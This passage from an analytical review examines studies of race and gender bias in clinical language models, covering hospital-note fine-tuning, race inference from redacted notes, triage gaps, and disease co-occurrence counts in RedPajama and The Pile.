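| High blood pressure | 0.413 | 0.437 | 0.440 | −0.402 | 55.8% |
| Mental illness | −0.414 | −0.164 | 0.084 | −0.263 | 48.4% |
| Painkillers | 1.295 | 2.127 | −0.077 | 0.105 | 56.9% |

Before training on the notes, the scores for male and female words differed significantly for two of the eight topics tested. Afterwards they differed significantly for seven, and the male score was higher in all seven. Mentioning an addiction hardly affected male words, but it made female words about 40% less likely, if the score of −0.515 is a natural logarithm.

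The two models differ only in the training on notes, so that training caused the shift. It is less clear what in the notes was responsible. Zhang and colleagues point out that men were the majority of patients with almost all of these conditions, but this does not fully explain the shift. Men made up 57.4% of patients with an addiction, barely more than their share of all MIMIC patients, which was about 56%. A model that had learned only these proportions would score about 0.02 for male words and −0.03 for female words. The actual male score is close to this, but the female score is far lower. The result for mental illness fits even worse, because most of those patients were women and the model still moved towards men.

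Copying might explain part of the mismatch, if clinicians copied entries about men's addictions into more notes than entries about women's. SciBERT may also have already had some of these associations but been unable to apply them to shorthand such as "50 yo" and "hx", which is rare in scientific papers. Repeating the test in plain English would help check this. Adding a condition with no obvious link to gender, such as a broken wrist, would show whether the model was pushed towards male words by any diagnosis at all.

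The paper did not compare the model's associations about race before and after training on hospital notes. Its opening example is about race, but it comes from SciBERT before that model was trained on any hospital notes, so MIMIC cannot be the source of the association. In the example, a patient "became belligerent and violent" and the model has to complete the words "sent to". It filled in "hospital" for a Caucasian or white patient and "prison" for an African American or Black one.

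### Gaps in 57 predictions

Zhang and colleagues also used the model trained on notes for 57 medical predictions. One was whether the patient would die in hospital, and the others were whether the patient had a particular illness or type of illness. For each prediction, they trained a small classifier on the model's numerical representation of the notes, the patient's age and scores for illness severity. They compared the classifier's recall, the share of true cases it finds, between groups of patients.

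| Group | Significant recall gaps, out of 57 | Gaps in the group's favour | Gaps left after correction for multiple tests | Of these, in the group's favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 13 | 8 | 6 | About 2 |
| English speakers | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| White patients | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Black patients | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Hispanic patients | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Asian patients | 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Medicare patients | 33 | 28 | 35 | 29 |
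| Medicaid patients | 20 | 4 | 19 | 3 |

According to the paper's abstract, the gaps often favour the majority group. That is doubtful for gender, because most of the gaps that survive the correction favour women. It is also doubtful for Black and White patients. With 57 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about three significant gaps, and the researchers compared each racial group with whichever other group differed from it most, which makes chance findings more likely. The results for Hispanic patients are more convincing, since all seven gaps went against them and survived the correction. The small counts still need caution, because the number of gaps for Medicare rises from 33 to 35 after the correction, which is impossible if both columns come from the same tests.

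Differences in illness rates between groups could explain many of the gaps. Each classifier applied one cut-off to all patients, so in a group with a higher average risk it would flag a larger share of people, finding more of the true cases but also raising more false alarms. This happened with Medicare patients, most of whom are 65 or older. The reverse was true of Hispanic patients. The correct answers also came from billing codes, so patients with undiagnosed illness counted as healthy.

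Zhang and colleagues did not run SciBERT on the same 57 predictions, so there is no baseline from a model without pretraining on the notes. Even with that baseline, the classifiers could have learned differences between groups from the MIMIC patients they were trained on. The researchers say they did not try to separate the possible sources of bias.

The researchers tried to remove gender from the model. During training, a second network tried to identify the patient's gender from the model's representation, and the researchers adjusted the model to make that network fail. The number of significant recall gaps between men and women fell from 13 to 9 before statistical correction. But a new classifier could still tell men's notes from women's with an AUC of 0.87, down from 0.92. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other,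 so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Race in notes without racial terms

A simpler idea is to delete the patient's race from the notes before training. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, tested what remains afterwards. They used nursing notes about Black and White patients: 668,768 notes on 28,032 patients from MIMIC-III, and about 3.6 million notes on 29,807 patients from Columbia University Medical Center in New York. They deleted "African-American", "African", "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White" from both sets. From the Columbia notes they also deleted area codes, neighbourhoods and hospitals that could reveal a patient's race.

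Their best model, which combined two methods based on word counts, could still predict patients' self-reported race, with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Unlike pre-trained models, these methods have no earlier training on web pages or papers, so everything they learned about race came from the notes and the patients' race labels. Because Adam and colleagues trained the model specifically to predict race, the result shows that the notes contain information about race, but not that a model trained for another purpose would use it.

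The strongest signals of a Black patient in both hospitals' notes included "sickle", from sickle cell disease, and asthma and high blood pressure. In Boston the top word was "mongolian", from "Mongolian spot", an old name for a blue-grey birthmark common in babies with darker skin. About a fifth of the Boston patients were newborns, but the AUC was also at least 0.80 in most of the adult units. In New York, "baptist" and "bible" pointed to Black patients, and "kosher", "hebrew" and "russian" to White ones.

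Words such as "reddened", "pale" and "ecchymotic" (bruised) were associated with White patients. Redness and bruising are harder to see on dark skin, so nurses may have accurately recorded what they saw but still missed injuries in Black patients. Adam and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it, because the notes are the only record of the patients' skin.

Other signals had no obvious medical explanation. Among married women in Boston, "husband" appeared in the notes of 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients, while "family members" appeared for 14% and 22%, respectively. A separate model based on SciBERT changed its prediction from Black to White when the researchers added a sentence describing the patient's mother as "loving and caring". "Difficult" was associated with Black patients in Boston, but it is sometimes used innocently in the phrase "difficult stick",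 meaning it is hard to get a needle into the patient's vein. That phrase appeared for 2.4% of Black patients and 1.1% of White patients. "Very difficult" also appeared more often for Black patients (4.9% compared with 3.9%).

Differences in illness explain some of the result, but probably not all of it. When Adam and colleagues removed the 25 most predictive words for each race, including the main diseases, the AUC fell only from 0.83 to 0.73.

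### Why weak clues are enough

Most of these words are weak evidence of race by themselves, but a model can combine them. For example, suppose a married woman in Boston is equally likely to be Black or White before anyone reads her notes. Her notes mention "family members", which is 1.6 times as common for married Black women as for married White women (22% compared with 14%). They never mention "husband", an omission that is 1.4 times as common for married Black women (50% compared with 36%). They also contain "difficult stick", which is 2.2 times as common for Black patients in general. If the three clues are independent, the odds that she is Black are 1.6 × 1.4 × 2.2, or roughly 4.8 to 1, a probability of 83%.

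The real figure would be lower, because a nurse who writes "family members" may have less reason to write "husband". But patients in the Boston data had an average of 24 notes each, with far more than three clues, and deleting one word leaves the other clues in place. An editor who wanted to remove all evidence of race would have to delete much of the medical history, the family visits and the description of the skin, which would leave the notes of little use.

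Medical records can also differ between demographic groups in ways other than word choice. *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias* (2025) found that children's mental health notes differed by sex in information density. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

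Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess the race of the patients in ten redacted notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time and called about three-quarters of their answers complete guesses. Adam and colleagues conclude that models can detect race where human experts cannot, but the comparison is unfair to the physicians because the ten notes included four that the model had classified correctly, four that it had got wrong and two on which it was unsure. The model would have been right about half the time on those notes too. The best model also had all of a patient's notes, while the physicians saw one note per patient. The survey is still good evidence that a doctor checking a single redacted note will seldom notice that it reveals the patient's race.

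### A planted bias in treatment

Adam and colleagues ran a simulation to find out whether hidden information about race could affect care. They took the real notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults and randomly assigned half of the patients an imaginary condition that needed treatment. They then invented unfair treatment decisions. In one version, 80% of White patients with the condition received the treatment, compared with 70% of Black patients. They trained a simple model to predict these decisions from the redacted notes and whether each patient had the condition.

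The model recommended treatment less often for Black patients, although its input did not state their race. A 10-percentage-point gap in the invented decisions produced a gap of about 3 points in the model's recommendations, and a 30-point gap produced one of nearly 10. The model reproduced only about a third of the bias, probably because it could not identify race perfectly.

Differences in illness cannot explain this gap, because the researchers assigned the condition at random. But they added the bias themselves, so the 3-point gap does not measure unfair treatment in Boston. The simulation shows that if past decisions were biased, a model could still learn part of the bias after racial terms were deleted from the notes.

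### Race inside newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have extended this work to larger models, but they concentrate on race and gender. None of those described below tests whether training on notes makes a model more likely to infer drug use. The closest evidence still comes from the small Llama model that Sakib's team fine-tuned on social histories, which wrongly inferred drug use less often afterwards.

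In *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), Liu, Qu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. Like other language models, Llama converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The researchers trained small classifiers to predict the patient's recorded race from these vectors. With five groups of equal size, guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifiers were right about 32% of the time when they used the average of all the vectors from a prompt, and about 23% when they used only the last vector. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) reports features in Google's Gemma 2 models that also predict race.

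Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama to write summaries of hospital stays, using up to 193,470 examples. Fine-tuning did not make race easier to predict from the last vector. The more flexible of their two classifiers was right 23.6% of the time before fine-tuning and 21.9% after, a difference that could be due to chance. Another classifier identified race about equally well from the models' summaries (about 30% correct) and from those written by clinicians (29.8%). In this case the model seems to have passed on information already in the notes.

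The researchers also trained Llama to summarise while making race harder to predict from its vectors. After 1,200 training steps, race could be predicted from the last vector with 20.3% accuracy, almost the same as guessing, and the summaries were nearly as good as those from ordinary fine-tuning. But accuracy from the averaged vectors stayed at about 32%, and after 2,000 steps race was again easier to predict from the last vector. A hospital that tested only the last vector after 1,200 steps would wrongly conclude that the model no longer contained information about race.

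A model may be able to detect a patient's race without using it to make its predictions. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* describes a model that reads pathology reports to identify where in the body a cancer began. Few of the features it relied on also helped to predict race, and removing those shared features changed its accuracy for White, Black and Asian patients by at most 1.1 percentage points. Pathology reports describe tissue and contain little about a patient's family or behaviour, so this result may not apply to nursing notes or social histories.

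Removing race from a model's input can also help, even if this doesn't hide it completely. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* found that a model trained on MIMIC-IV emergency data missed more of the Black and Hispanic patients who were admitted when it was given the patient's race. However, models don't always do worse for the same groups. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) compared several models trained on hospital records and found that most slightly favoured Black patients and performed worst for Asian patients.

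### Triage scores for men and women

The best recent evidence that a model can learn a bias from hospital records is about gender. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez et al., 2025) fine-tuned Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion weights, to predict the urgency scores that nurses gave emergency patients in Bordeaux, and did the same with MIMIC-IV. A second model then rewrote each test case, changing the patient's sex but not the medical details. Two reviewers, one of them an emergency physician, checked 750 of the rewritten cases and found no failures.

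Changing the patient's sex changed the predicted score in 8.4% of the Bordeaux cases and 28.2% of the MIMIC-IV cases, which come from Boston. Most of these changes cancelled out, because some raised the predicted urgency and others lowered it. The female version was still more likely to receive the less urgent score, by 1.1 percentage points in Bordeaux and 2.2 in Boston. The average difference was only 0.01 to 0.02 of a level on the triage scale, and Guerra-Adames and colleagues do not claim that it harmed anyone.

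They also compared Mistral NeMo with a BERT-type model trained only on the Bordeaux records, with no web pages. The imbalance in less urgent scores was almost the same, at 1.1 points for Mistral NeMo and 1.0 for the BERT-type model. For more urgent scores, it was 1.0 points for Mistral NeMo and 0.4 for the BERT-type model, and the lower figure was barely distinguishable from zero. The hospital's records were therefore enough to give a model at least part of the bias, although general pre-training may have added to it.

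The imbalance appeared mainly in cases that female nurses had handled and was close to zero for male nurses, which suggests that it came from the nurses' decisions. The model's input included the nurse's sex, so it could learn a different pattern for each group. Male nurses handled far fewer cases, and the study cannot show why the groups differed. Both models learned from scores that nurses had assigned, so this is evidence about bias in recorded decisions, which may have little to do with the wording of the notes.

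Guerra-Adames and colleagues nearly eliminated the gap in Boston by replacing the gendered words in the MIMIC-IV notes with neutral ones, deleting the sex field and retraining the model. The difference between men's and women's average predicted scores fell from 0.033 of a level to 0.0005, and the model agreed with the nurses slightly better than before. This worked better than deleting racial terms did in Adam's simulation, probably because the triage gap was tiny and depended on explicit mentions of sex. The model may still be able to recognise many women from complaints such as bleeding in pregnancy, since equal averages do not rule that out.

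A similar bias can appear without training on the hospital's records. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) gave ready-made models 9,346 emergency cases based on MIMIC-IV, each with a copy that changed the patient's gender. In DeepSeek-V3.1, changing the gender alone shifted the triage scores in a consistent direction, with a female-to-male ratio of 1.57 (1 means no imbalance). Gemini 3 Flash had a ratio of 1.00 in that test and shifted only when the patient's first name changed as well. If a hospital fine-tunes such a model and then finds a gender gap, it would need to test the original model to tell whether its own notes caused the gap.

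### Word counts as a guide to what a model learns

If a model learns the associations in notes directly, a word that is more common in notes about Black patients should also be more probable when the model's input describes a Black patient. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, tested this on ClinicalBERT, another BERT model trained further on MIMIC-III. Soetan inserted descriptions such as "Black female" or "White male" into 98 sentences from real notes and measured the probability of words such as "refused" and "agitated".

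Of 32 significant differences between groups in the model's predictions, 21 went in the opposite direction to the word counts. For example, "refused" appeared 15.4 times per 10,000 words in notes about Black patients and 7.8 times in notes about White patients, but the model gave the word a lower probability for a Black woman than for a White man. Soetan concludes that most of the bias comes from the model rather than its training data.

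The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The published rates are consistent with a sample of about 89,000 words for White patients, 13,000 for Black patients and little more than 2,000 each for Hispanic and Asian patients, a tiny part of a collection of about 2 million notes. In such a sample, "agitated" would have appeared six times for Black patients. If it had appeared five times, two of the contradictions would have been agreements. The paper's tables also list only 17 of the 32 differences, and the racial difference for "compliance" in its appendix is the reverse of the one in its main table.

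The main problem, which a larger sample would not solve, is that the counts and the model are based on different information about race. Soetan sorted the notes by the race recorded in the hospital's database, but ClinicalBERT was not trained on that database. It could learn to associate "refused" with "Black" only from passages that mentioned both or contained other clues to the patient's race. If a note records that a Black patient refused dialysis but doesn't mention his race, it adds to the count for Black patients but does little to strengthen the model's association between the two words.

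Soetan also did not test the model before it was trained on the notes, so its unexpected answers may come from the web pages, books or medical papers used in its earlier training. A fairer test of whether the model learned its associations from the notes would count words only in passages that mention race, and would run the earlier version of the model on the same 98 sentences.

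## Counts of disease and race in two web corpora

Soetan sorted hospital notes by the patient's race in the hospital's database, so many of the counted passages never mentioned race. Counts of web text avoid this problem because, without a patient database, researchers can count only passages in which a racial term appears near a disease. Two teams with some members in common have made such counts in corpora that developers have used to train language models. Their results disagree about which racial group appears most often near diseases, and neither reliably predicts which group a model will associate with a disease.

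### How a co-occurrence count works

Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, drew up lists of words for 18 diseases, six racial groups and two genders. Their program finds each disease word in the corpus and checks a set number of words around it, known as the window, for terms from the other lists. A 100-word window takes in the 50 words before the disease word and the 50 after it. An invented sentence shows what the program records:

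> A Black nurse measured his blood pressure and explained that untreated hypertension can damage the white matter of the brain.

With a 20-word window, the program checks ten words on either side of "hypertension". "Black" is the tenth word before it, "his" is the seventh before it and "white" is the fourth after it. The program records hypertension once with Black people, once with White people and once with men. Only "his" refers to the patient. "Black" describes the nurse, and "white" is part of "white matter", a type of brain tissue. With a ten-word window, the program would record only "white".

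The researchers then divide the number of windows that contain a term for a group by the total number of windows for the disease. If 40 of 1,000 windows around "hypertension" contain a term for Black people, the result is 4%.

### What the two corpora contain

Hansen and colleagues searched RedPajama-V1, a reconstruction by the company Together AI of the text that Meta used to train its first LLaMA model. The reconstruction contains about 1.2 trillion tokens (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024, *RedPajama*). The other corpus is The Pile, which the research group EleutherAI assembled from 22 sources (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021, *The Pile*). EleutherAI repeats some sources to give them extra weight, and the percentages below include the repeats.

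| Share of the text (%) | RedPajama-V1 | The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.0 | 28.1 |
| Medical papers, abstracts and grant summaries | None | 17.8 |
| Books | 2.1 | 15.0 |
| Computer code and question-and-answer sites | 6.5 | 12.7 |
| Papers in mathematics, physics and computing | 2.3 | 9.0 |
| Court opinions and patents | None | 9.8 |
| Wikipedia | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Other | None | 6.1 |

PubMed Central, a free archive of full papers, makes up 14.40% of The Pile and provides most of its medical text. Abstracts from the larger PubMed database add 3.07%. RedPajama has no dedicated medical source, although its web pages must include some medical articles.

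Hansen and colleagues do not make clear how much of RedPajama they searched. They give its size as 1.2 trillion tokens but list only six of its seven sources, omitting the largest, a collection of web pages with 878 billion tokens. If they also left it out of the search, they searched only about a quarter of the corpus, and more than half of that was C4, a smaller collection of web pages.

### Race near 18 diseases in RedPajama

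Hansen and colleagues found racial terms near 8.23% of disease mentions and gendered terms near 43.27%, using 100-word windows. The gendered share ranged from about 4% in computer code to 64% in books.

The 8.23% figure is only approximate. The paper counts 1,023,803 disease mentions near a racial term and 8,630,598 near a gendered term. Dividing these counts by their percentages gives totals of about 12 million and 20 million disease mentions, but the two totals should be the same. If the larger one is correct, racial terms appeared near only about 5% of mentions.

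Terms for Black people made up 45.70% of the racial terms, though Black people are about 12% of the US population. Terms for White people made up 37.66%, below their 57.84% share of the population. Hispanic people were also underrepresented, at 7.89% of terms and 18.73% of the population. The gap between Black and White terms looks much smaller as a share of all disease mentions. If it is right that 8.23% of disease mentions had a racial term nearby, roughly 3.8% had a Black term nearby and 3.1% had a White one.

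The population is also an imperfect comparison, because the 18 diseases are not equally common in every group; hypertension, for example, is more common among Black Americans than White Americans. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared the terms with estimates of each group's share of real cases. Black people were still overrepresented for every disease except hepatitis B, so higher rates of illness do not fully explain the result.

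### Patients invented by GPT-4

The list of 18 diseases came from an earlier experiment, *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, in which Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 invent patients with each disease. Hansen and colleagues compared the race of those invented patients with their own counts and with real cases.

| Group and disease | Share of racial terms in RedPajama, compared with real cases | Share of GPT-4's patients, compared with real cases |
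|---|---|---|
| Black people, hypertension | Slightly too high | Far too high |
| Asian people, hepatitis B | Slightly too high | Far too high |
| Hispanic people, tuberculosis | Too low | Too high |

Black people were also overrepresented among GPT-4's patients with prostate cancer, HIV/AIDS, lupus and sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. For each disease, the overrepresentation was greater than in the text. If GPT-4 learned from similar text, it exaggerated the imbalance.

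Tuberculosis does not fit this explanation. Hispanic and Asian terms were both rarer near the disease in RedPajama than real cases would suggest, but GPT-4 made too many of its tuberculosis patients Hispanic and a relatively high share of them Asian. A model that simply copied RedPajama's frequencies would have made too few patients Hispanic or Asian.

Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model may learn a strong association from a small amount of text, or may connect race with a disease indirectly, for example through poverty. Their method would miss both effects. It gives equal weight to a sentence stating that tuberculosis is more common among Hispanic people and a news story that happens to mention a Hispanic doctor and a tuberculosis clinic, although a language model could learn much more from the sentence.

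Terms for White people, by contrast, were overrepresented near mentions of tuberculosis. Some of these matches may not refer to race, since the "white plague" is an old name for the disease.

The comparison with GPT-4 has a more basic weakness because RedPajama is only a stand-in for the model's undisclosed training text. Training after pre-training may also have changed GPT-4's choice of patients. To test whether a model follows the counts in its training text, researchers need a model whose training text they can search.

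### White terms first in one corpus, Black terms in the other

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) used such models. They first expanded Hansen's word lists to cover 89 diseases and counted co-occurrences in The Pile. Terms for White people were the most common racial terms near mentions of 87 of the 89 diseases, which seems to contradict the result from RedPajama.

Much of the conflict comes from asking two different questions. Chen and colleagues ranked the groups by raw counts, while Hansen and colleagues compared each group's share with its share of the population. *Cross-Care* gives the raw counts for 15 diseases, and adding them up makes a comparison possible:

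| Share (%) | RedPajama, 18 diseases | The Pile, 15 diseases | US population |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 37.7 | 49.3 | 57.8 |
| Black | 45.7 | 29.5 | 12.1 |
| Hispanic | 7.9 | 8.0 | 18.7 |
| Asian | 5.6 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| Native American or Indigenous | 2.3 | 4.4 | 0.7 |

Black people are overrepresented by a factor of 3.8 in RedPajama and about 2.5 in The Pile. White people have the highest count in The Pile but are still underrepresented, because they are by far the largest group in the population.

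The corpora still differ, with 121 Black terms for every 100 White terms in RedPajama and 60 in The Pile. Window size is unlikely to explain this. Hansen and colleagues got consistent results with windows from 20 to 500 words, and saw some variation only when they counted whole documents. Chen and colleagues got the same rankings with windows of 50, 100 and 250 tokens.

The choice of diseases may explain part of the difference, because Hansen's list includes several that writers often discuss in connection with Black patients, such as sarcoidosis and lupus. But hypertension is on both lists, and in The Pile it appears with only 58 Black terms for every 100 White ones. The highest figure among the 15 diseases counted in The Pile is 80, for mental illness. The two teams also used different word lists.

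Words with several meanings are another likely cause. Chen and colleagues give the example of "white blood cells". They tried software that distinguishes such phrases from references to race, but it was too slow for a corpus of this size, so their final counts include both. Medical papers often mention white blood cells and white matter, and The Pile contains far more medical papers than RedPajama. This could raise The Pile's count of White terms without any difference in how writers describe patients. Phrases such as "black box", which computing researchers might use for a model that predicts diabetes, could inflate the Black count.

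Gao and colleagues avoided most of this ambiguity in an earlier study of race in The Pile by searching for phrases such as "black man" and "white woman". They looked at text on all subjects, not just disease. The four words most strongly associated with Black people were "unarmed", "civil", "criminal" and "scary". Average sentiment, an automatic score of how positive or negative the surrounding words are, was negative for every racial group and lowest for Black people. They suspect this is partly due to news reports, which often describe suspects by race. A model trained on The Pile could therefore have learned to associate Black people with crime from nonmedical text alone.

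Searching both corpora with the same word list, the same diseases and phrases like Gao's would show how much of the difference is real. Neither team has published such a comparison.

### When writers leave whiteness unstated

Hansen and colleagues offer another reason for the high share of terms for Black people. Many writers treat White people as the default and mention a person's race only when the person is not White. A text about ten White patients and two Black patients might then contain two racial terms, both for Black people.

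Hospital clinicians also mention race more often in notes about Black patients than in notes about White patients. *Differential Documentation of Race in the First Line of the History* (Balderston, Gertz and colleagues, 2021) examined the records of 1,200 patients admitted for one of six reasons, including pneumonia, breast cancer and car accidents. Clinicians stated the race of 33.1% of Black patients and 16.4% of White patients in the account of the present illness. After adjustment for other factors, the odds were 1.57 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. Black clinicians were less likely than White clinicians to mention a patient's race.

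Teaching cases for medical students usually don't mention race. *Race, ethnicity, and gender representation in clinical case vignettes* reports that race was unspecified in 76.6% of 278 cases at a North Carolina medical school and 96.7% of 983 cases at one in Minnesota. White patients outnumbered Black patients in the North Carolina cases, at 19.7% of all cases compared with 7.9%. But the state's population was 70.6% White and 22.2% Black, so Black patients were somewhat overrepresented among the cases that specified race. In the Pile, White people also have the highest raw counts but are underrepresented.

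Unstated whiteness probably accounts for only part of the excess of Black terms, especially in RedPajama. The United States has about 21 Black people for every 100 White people, so by a rough calculation, writers would have to be about 2.9 times as likely to mention race for a Black person as for a White person to produce the 60 Black terms per 100 White ones in The Pile. For RedPajama, the figure is 5.8. In the hospital notes, the ratio was only about 2, before adjustment. Web writers may leave whiteness unstated more often than clinicians do, and higher rates of some diseases among Black people would slightly reduce the figures for the two corpora.

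The habit could also help explain the races GPT-4 gives the patients it describes. If a prompt requires the model to give a patient's race, the closest examples in its training text are passages in which the writer chose to mention race, and Black patients are overrepresented in those passages. The model could therefore produce too many Black patients even if the training text as a whole described Black patients in the right proportion.

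### Measuring agreement with Kendall's tau

For each disease, Chen and colleagues compared how the racial groups ranked in the counts from The Pile, in official US disease rates and in a model's logits. They could use the official rates for only 15 diseases, because the figures for the other 74 were too inconsistent.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau (τ), which is based on how two rankings order each pair of groups. A pair is concordant if both rankings put it in the same order and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. Without ties, the formula is τ = (*C* − *D*) / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2], where *C* is the number of concordant pairs, *D* the number of discordant pairs and *n* the number of groups. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1. A score near zero means that one ranking doesn't help predict the other.

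The paper's figures for diabetes make a convenient example:

| Group | Co-occurrences with diabetes in The Pile | Rank | Real cases per 10,000 people | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 129,358 | 1 | 860 | 5 |
| Black | 73,293 | 2 | 1,310 | 3 |
| Asian | 28,723 | 3 | 1,140 | 4 |
| Hispanic | 24,370 | 4 | 1,320 | 2 |
| Indigenous | 13,062 | 5 | 2,350 | 1 |

Five groups make ten pairs. Both rankings place Black people above Asian people, but the other nine pairs are in opposite order, so τ is (1 − 9)/10, or −0.8.

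Indigenous people have the highest rate of diabetes but the fewest mentions, largely because they are a small part of the population. A raw count depends on group size, unlike the number of cases per 10,000 people, so this very low score does not mean that writers were wrong about diabetes.

The same problem affects all 15 diseases. The average τ between The Pile's counts and the real rates, calculated from the published table, is about −0.05. Dividing each count by the group's share of the population raises the average to about 0.3, mainly because Indigenous people move from last place to first or second. The text therefore contains some information about which groups have higher rates, but it is hard to see when groups are ranked by raw counts.

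The official rates also have faults. The table gives the rate of perforated ulcer among White people as 570 per 10,000, or 5.7%. That is far too high for a surgical emergency and probably refers to stomach ulcers of any kind. It also lists the rate of chronic kidney disease among Indigenous people as zero, which must be a gap in the data.

### How closely the models followed the counts

Chen and colleagues used two model families, Pythia and Mamba, as their controlled group because their only training text was The Pile. The Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion weights and the Mamba models from 130 million to 2.8 billion, all small by current standards. One of the Mamba models they list may not belong in this group, since its name indicates that it was trained on SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama.

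For each disease and group, the researchers filled in ten sentence templates, such as "[disease] is more common in [group] patients", and averaged the logits. The group with the highest average ranked first. Three results bear on whether the models had learned from the counts:

- Agreement with real disease rates was close to zero for models of every size, for both race and gender.
- The models usually agreed better with The Pile's counts than with the real rates, especially for gender. But the larger the model, the less its gender results followed the counts.
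- Agreement on the top-ranked racial group was generally poor. The models often put Black people first, although White people came first in The Pile for almost every disease.

The models also ranked Hispanic people second from last for nearly every disease, whereas in The Pile Indigenous people ranked second from last for 86 of the 89. Pacific Islanders came last in both the models' rankings and the counts. The rankings matched the counts no better for diseases that appeared often in The Pile than for rare ones, so a lack of examples does not seem to explain the mismatch.

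The near-zero agreement with real rates is less serious than it sounds, because the Pile's raw counts have almost no agreement with those rates either. A model that followed the counts perfectly would also have scored about zero. Averaging the templates also mixes rates with numbers of patients. Indigenous people have the highest rate of diabetes, but about half of Americans with diabetes are White. An accurate model should therefore favor "Indigenous" in "diabetes is more common in [group] patients" and "White" in "diabetes patients are usually [group]".

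The poor agreement on race is stronger evidence that counts do not determine a model's output, but it too may have a technical explanation. "Black" is a common word and "Pacific Islander" a rare phrase, so a model may give one a higher probability than the other in almost any sentence. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this in their test of BERT, but the formula in *Cross-Care* does not correct for it, so some of its rankings may reflect how common a group's name is after words like "among", whatever the disease.

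Results from newer models make this more likely. Chen and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B ranked Asian people first for all 89 diseases when tested in English, but Black people first for all 89 when tested in French. Real disease rates do not depend on the language of the question, and no group has the highest rate of every disease.

The gender scores have a similar weakness. The official rates cover only men and women, so each disease provides a single pair and scores either 1 or −1. Men have the higher rate for 9 of the 15 diseases, so a model that ranked men above women regardless of the disease would score (9 − 6)/15, or 0.20. Several models in the paper score exactly 0.20 and put men first for all 89 diseases.

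Co-occurrence counts are therefore a weak guide to a model's behavior. They show that a corpus mentions some groups near diseases more often than others, and they correctly predict that the least-mentioned group will rank last. They do not reliably predict which racial group a model will rank first, even when researchers can search its entire training text. Neither paper gives figures for drug use, so these counts reveal little about it.

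The choice of training text can still affect a model's biases. In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025), models trained on a healthcare corpus called HC4 had different biases in opioid prescribing from models trained on general web pages. But it is hard to tell from word counts alone what a model will learn from a corpus.

### Later training

Chen and colleagues also tested models that had been trained further after pre-training, on example conversations, people's preferences between answers, or medical text. For English, the table shows how many of the 89 diseases each model associated most strongly with Black or White people. Meditron and BioMistral are the medical models.

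| Model | Further training | Black people first | White people first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | None | 70 | 19 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | Human feedback | 86 | 3 |
| Tulu 2 70B | Example conversations | 65 | 24 |
| Tulu 2 70B DPO | Preferences between answers | 54 | 34 |
| Meditron 70B | Medical text | 60 | 29 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 51 | 38 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Human feedback | 62 | 27 |
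| Mistral 7B SFT | Example conversations | 2 | 87 |
| Zephyr 7B | Preferences between answers | 6 | 83 |
| BioMistral 7B | Medical text | 74 | 15 |

According to the paper's text, every alignment method reduced the Llama 2 models' preference for Black people, but in its table the chat version's figure rose from 70 diseases to 86. Training on example conversations had little effect on Llama 2 but almost eliminated Mistral's preference for Black people.

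Training on medical text also had no consistent effect on how strongly the models associated Black people with disease. Meditron ranked Black people first for fewer diseases than Llama 2 did, while BioMistral ranked them first for more diseases than either Mistral 7B or its Instruct version.

None of the further training made the models' racial rankings accurate. Meditron's agreement with real rates is slightly better than Llama 2's in one version of the paper (−0.14 compared with −0.17) and slightly worse in another (−0.19 compared with −0.11). All four scores are close enough to zero that these differences hardly matter.

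The effects of later training also depended on language. All five Llama 2 models in the table ranked White people first for all 89 diseases in Chinese and French, and Black people first for all 89 in Spanish. Chen and colleagues found that alignment mostly changed a model's choices in the language of the alignment data. They infer that the mix of pre-training text matters more than later training. That is plausible, but they did not vary the pre-training text of these models, and they say they have no good explanation for the differences between languages.

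### Tracing an answer to training documents

*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a newer tool for OLMo, a family of models whose developer, Ai2, has published the full training data. The tool finds passages in a model's response that appear word for word in that data and shows the documents that contain them. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response.

If OLMo described an invented patient with sarcoidosis as "a 35-year-old Black woman", the tool could find the documents in OLMo's training text that contain those words. Finding them would not prove that they caused the description. They might be about a different disease, and the model might have learned the association from thousands of articles that used other words. No published medical study appears to have used the tool to investigate bias.

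Text matching is even less useful for short answers. *DebugLM* (2026) tested a standard search method that looks for the training documents with the most similar wording. On one set of questions with short answers, it never identified the right source. A response such as "yes" or "current drug use" matches too many documents to identify its source. DebugLM instead adds source labels to the training data, so that the model learns to name the dataset behind each answer. The developer must add these labels before training, so the method cannot explain the behaviour of an existing model.

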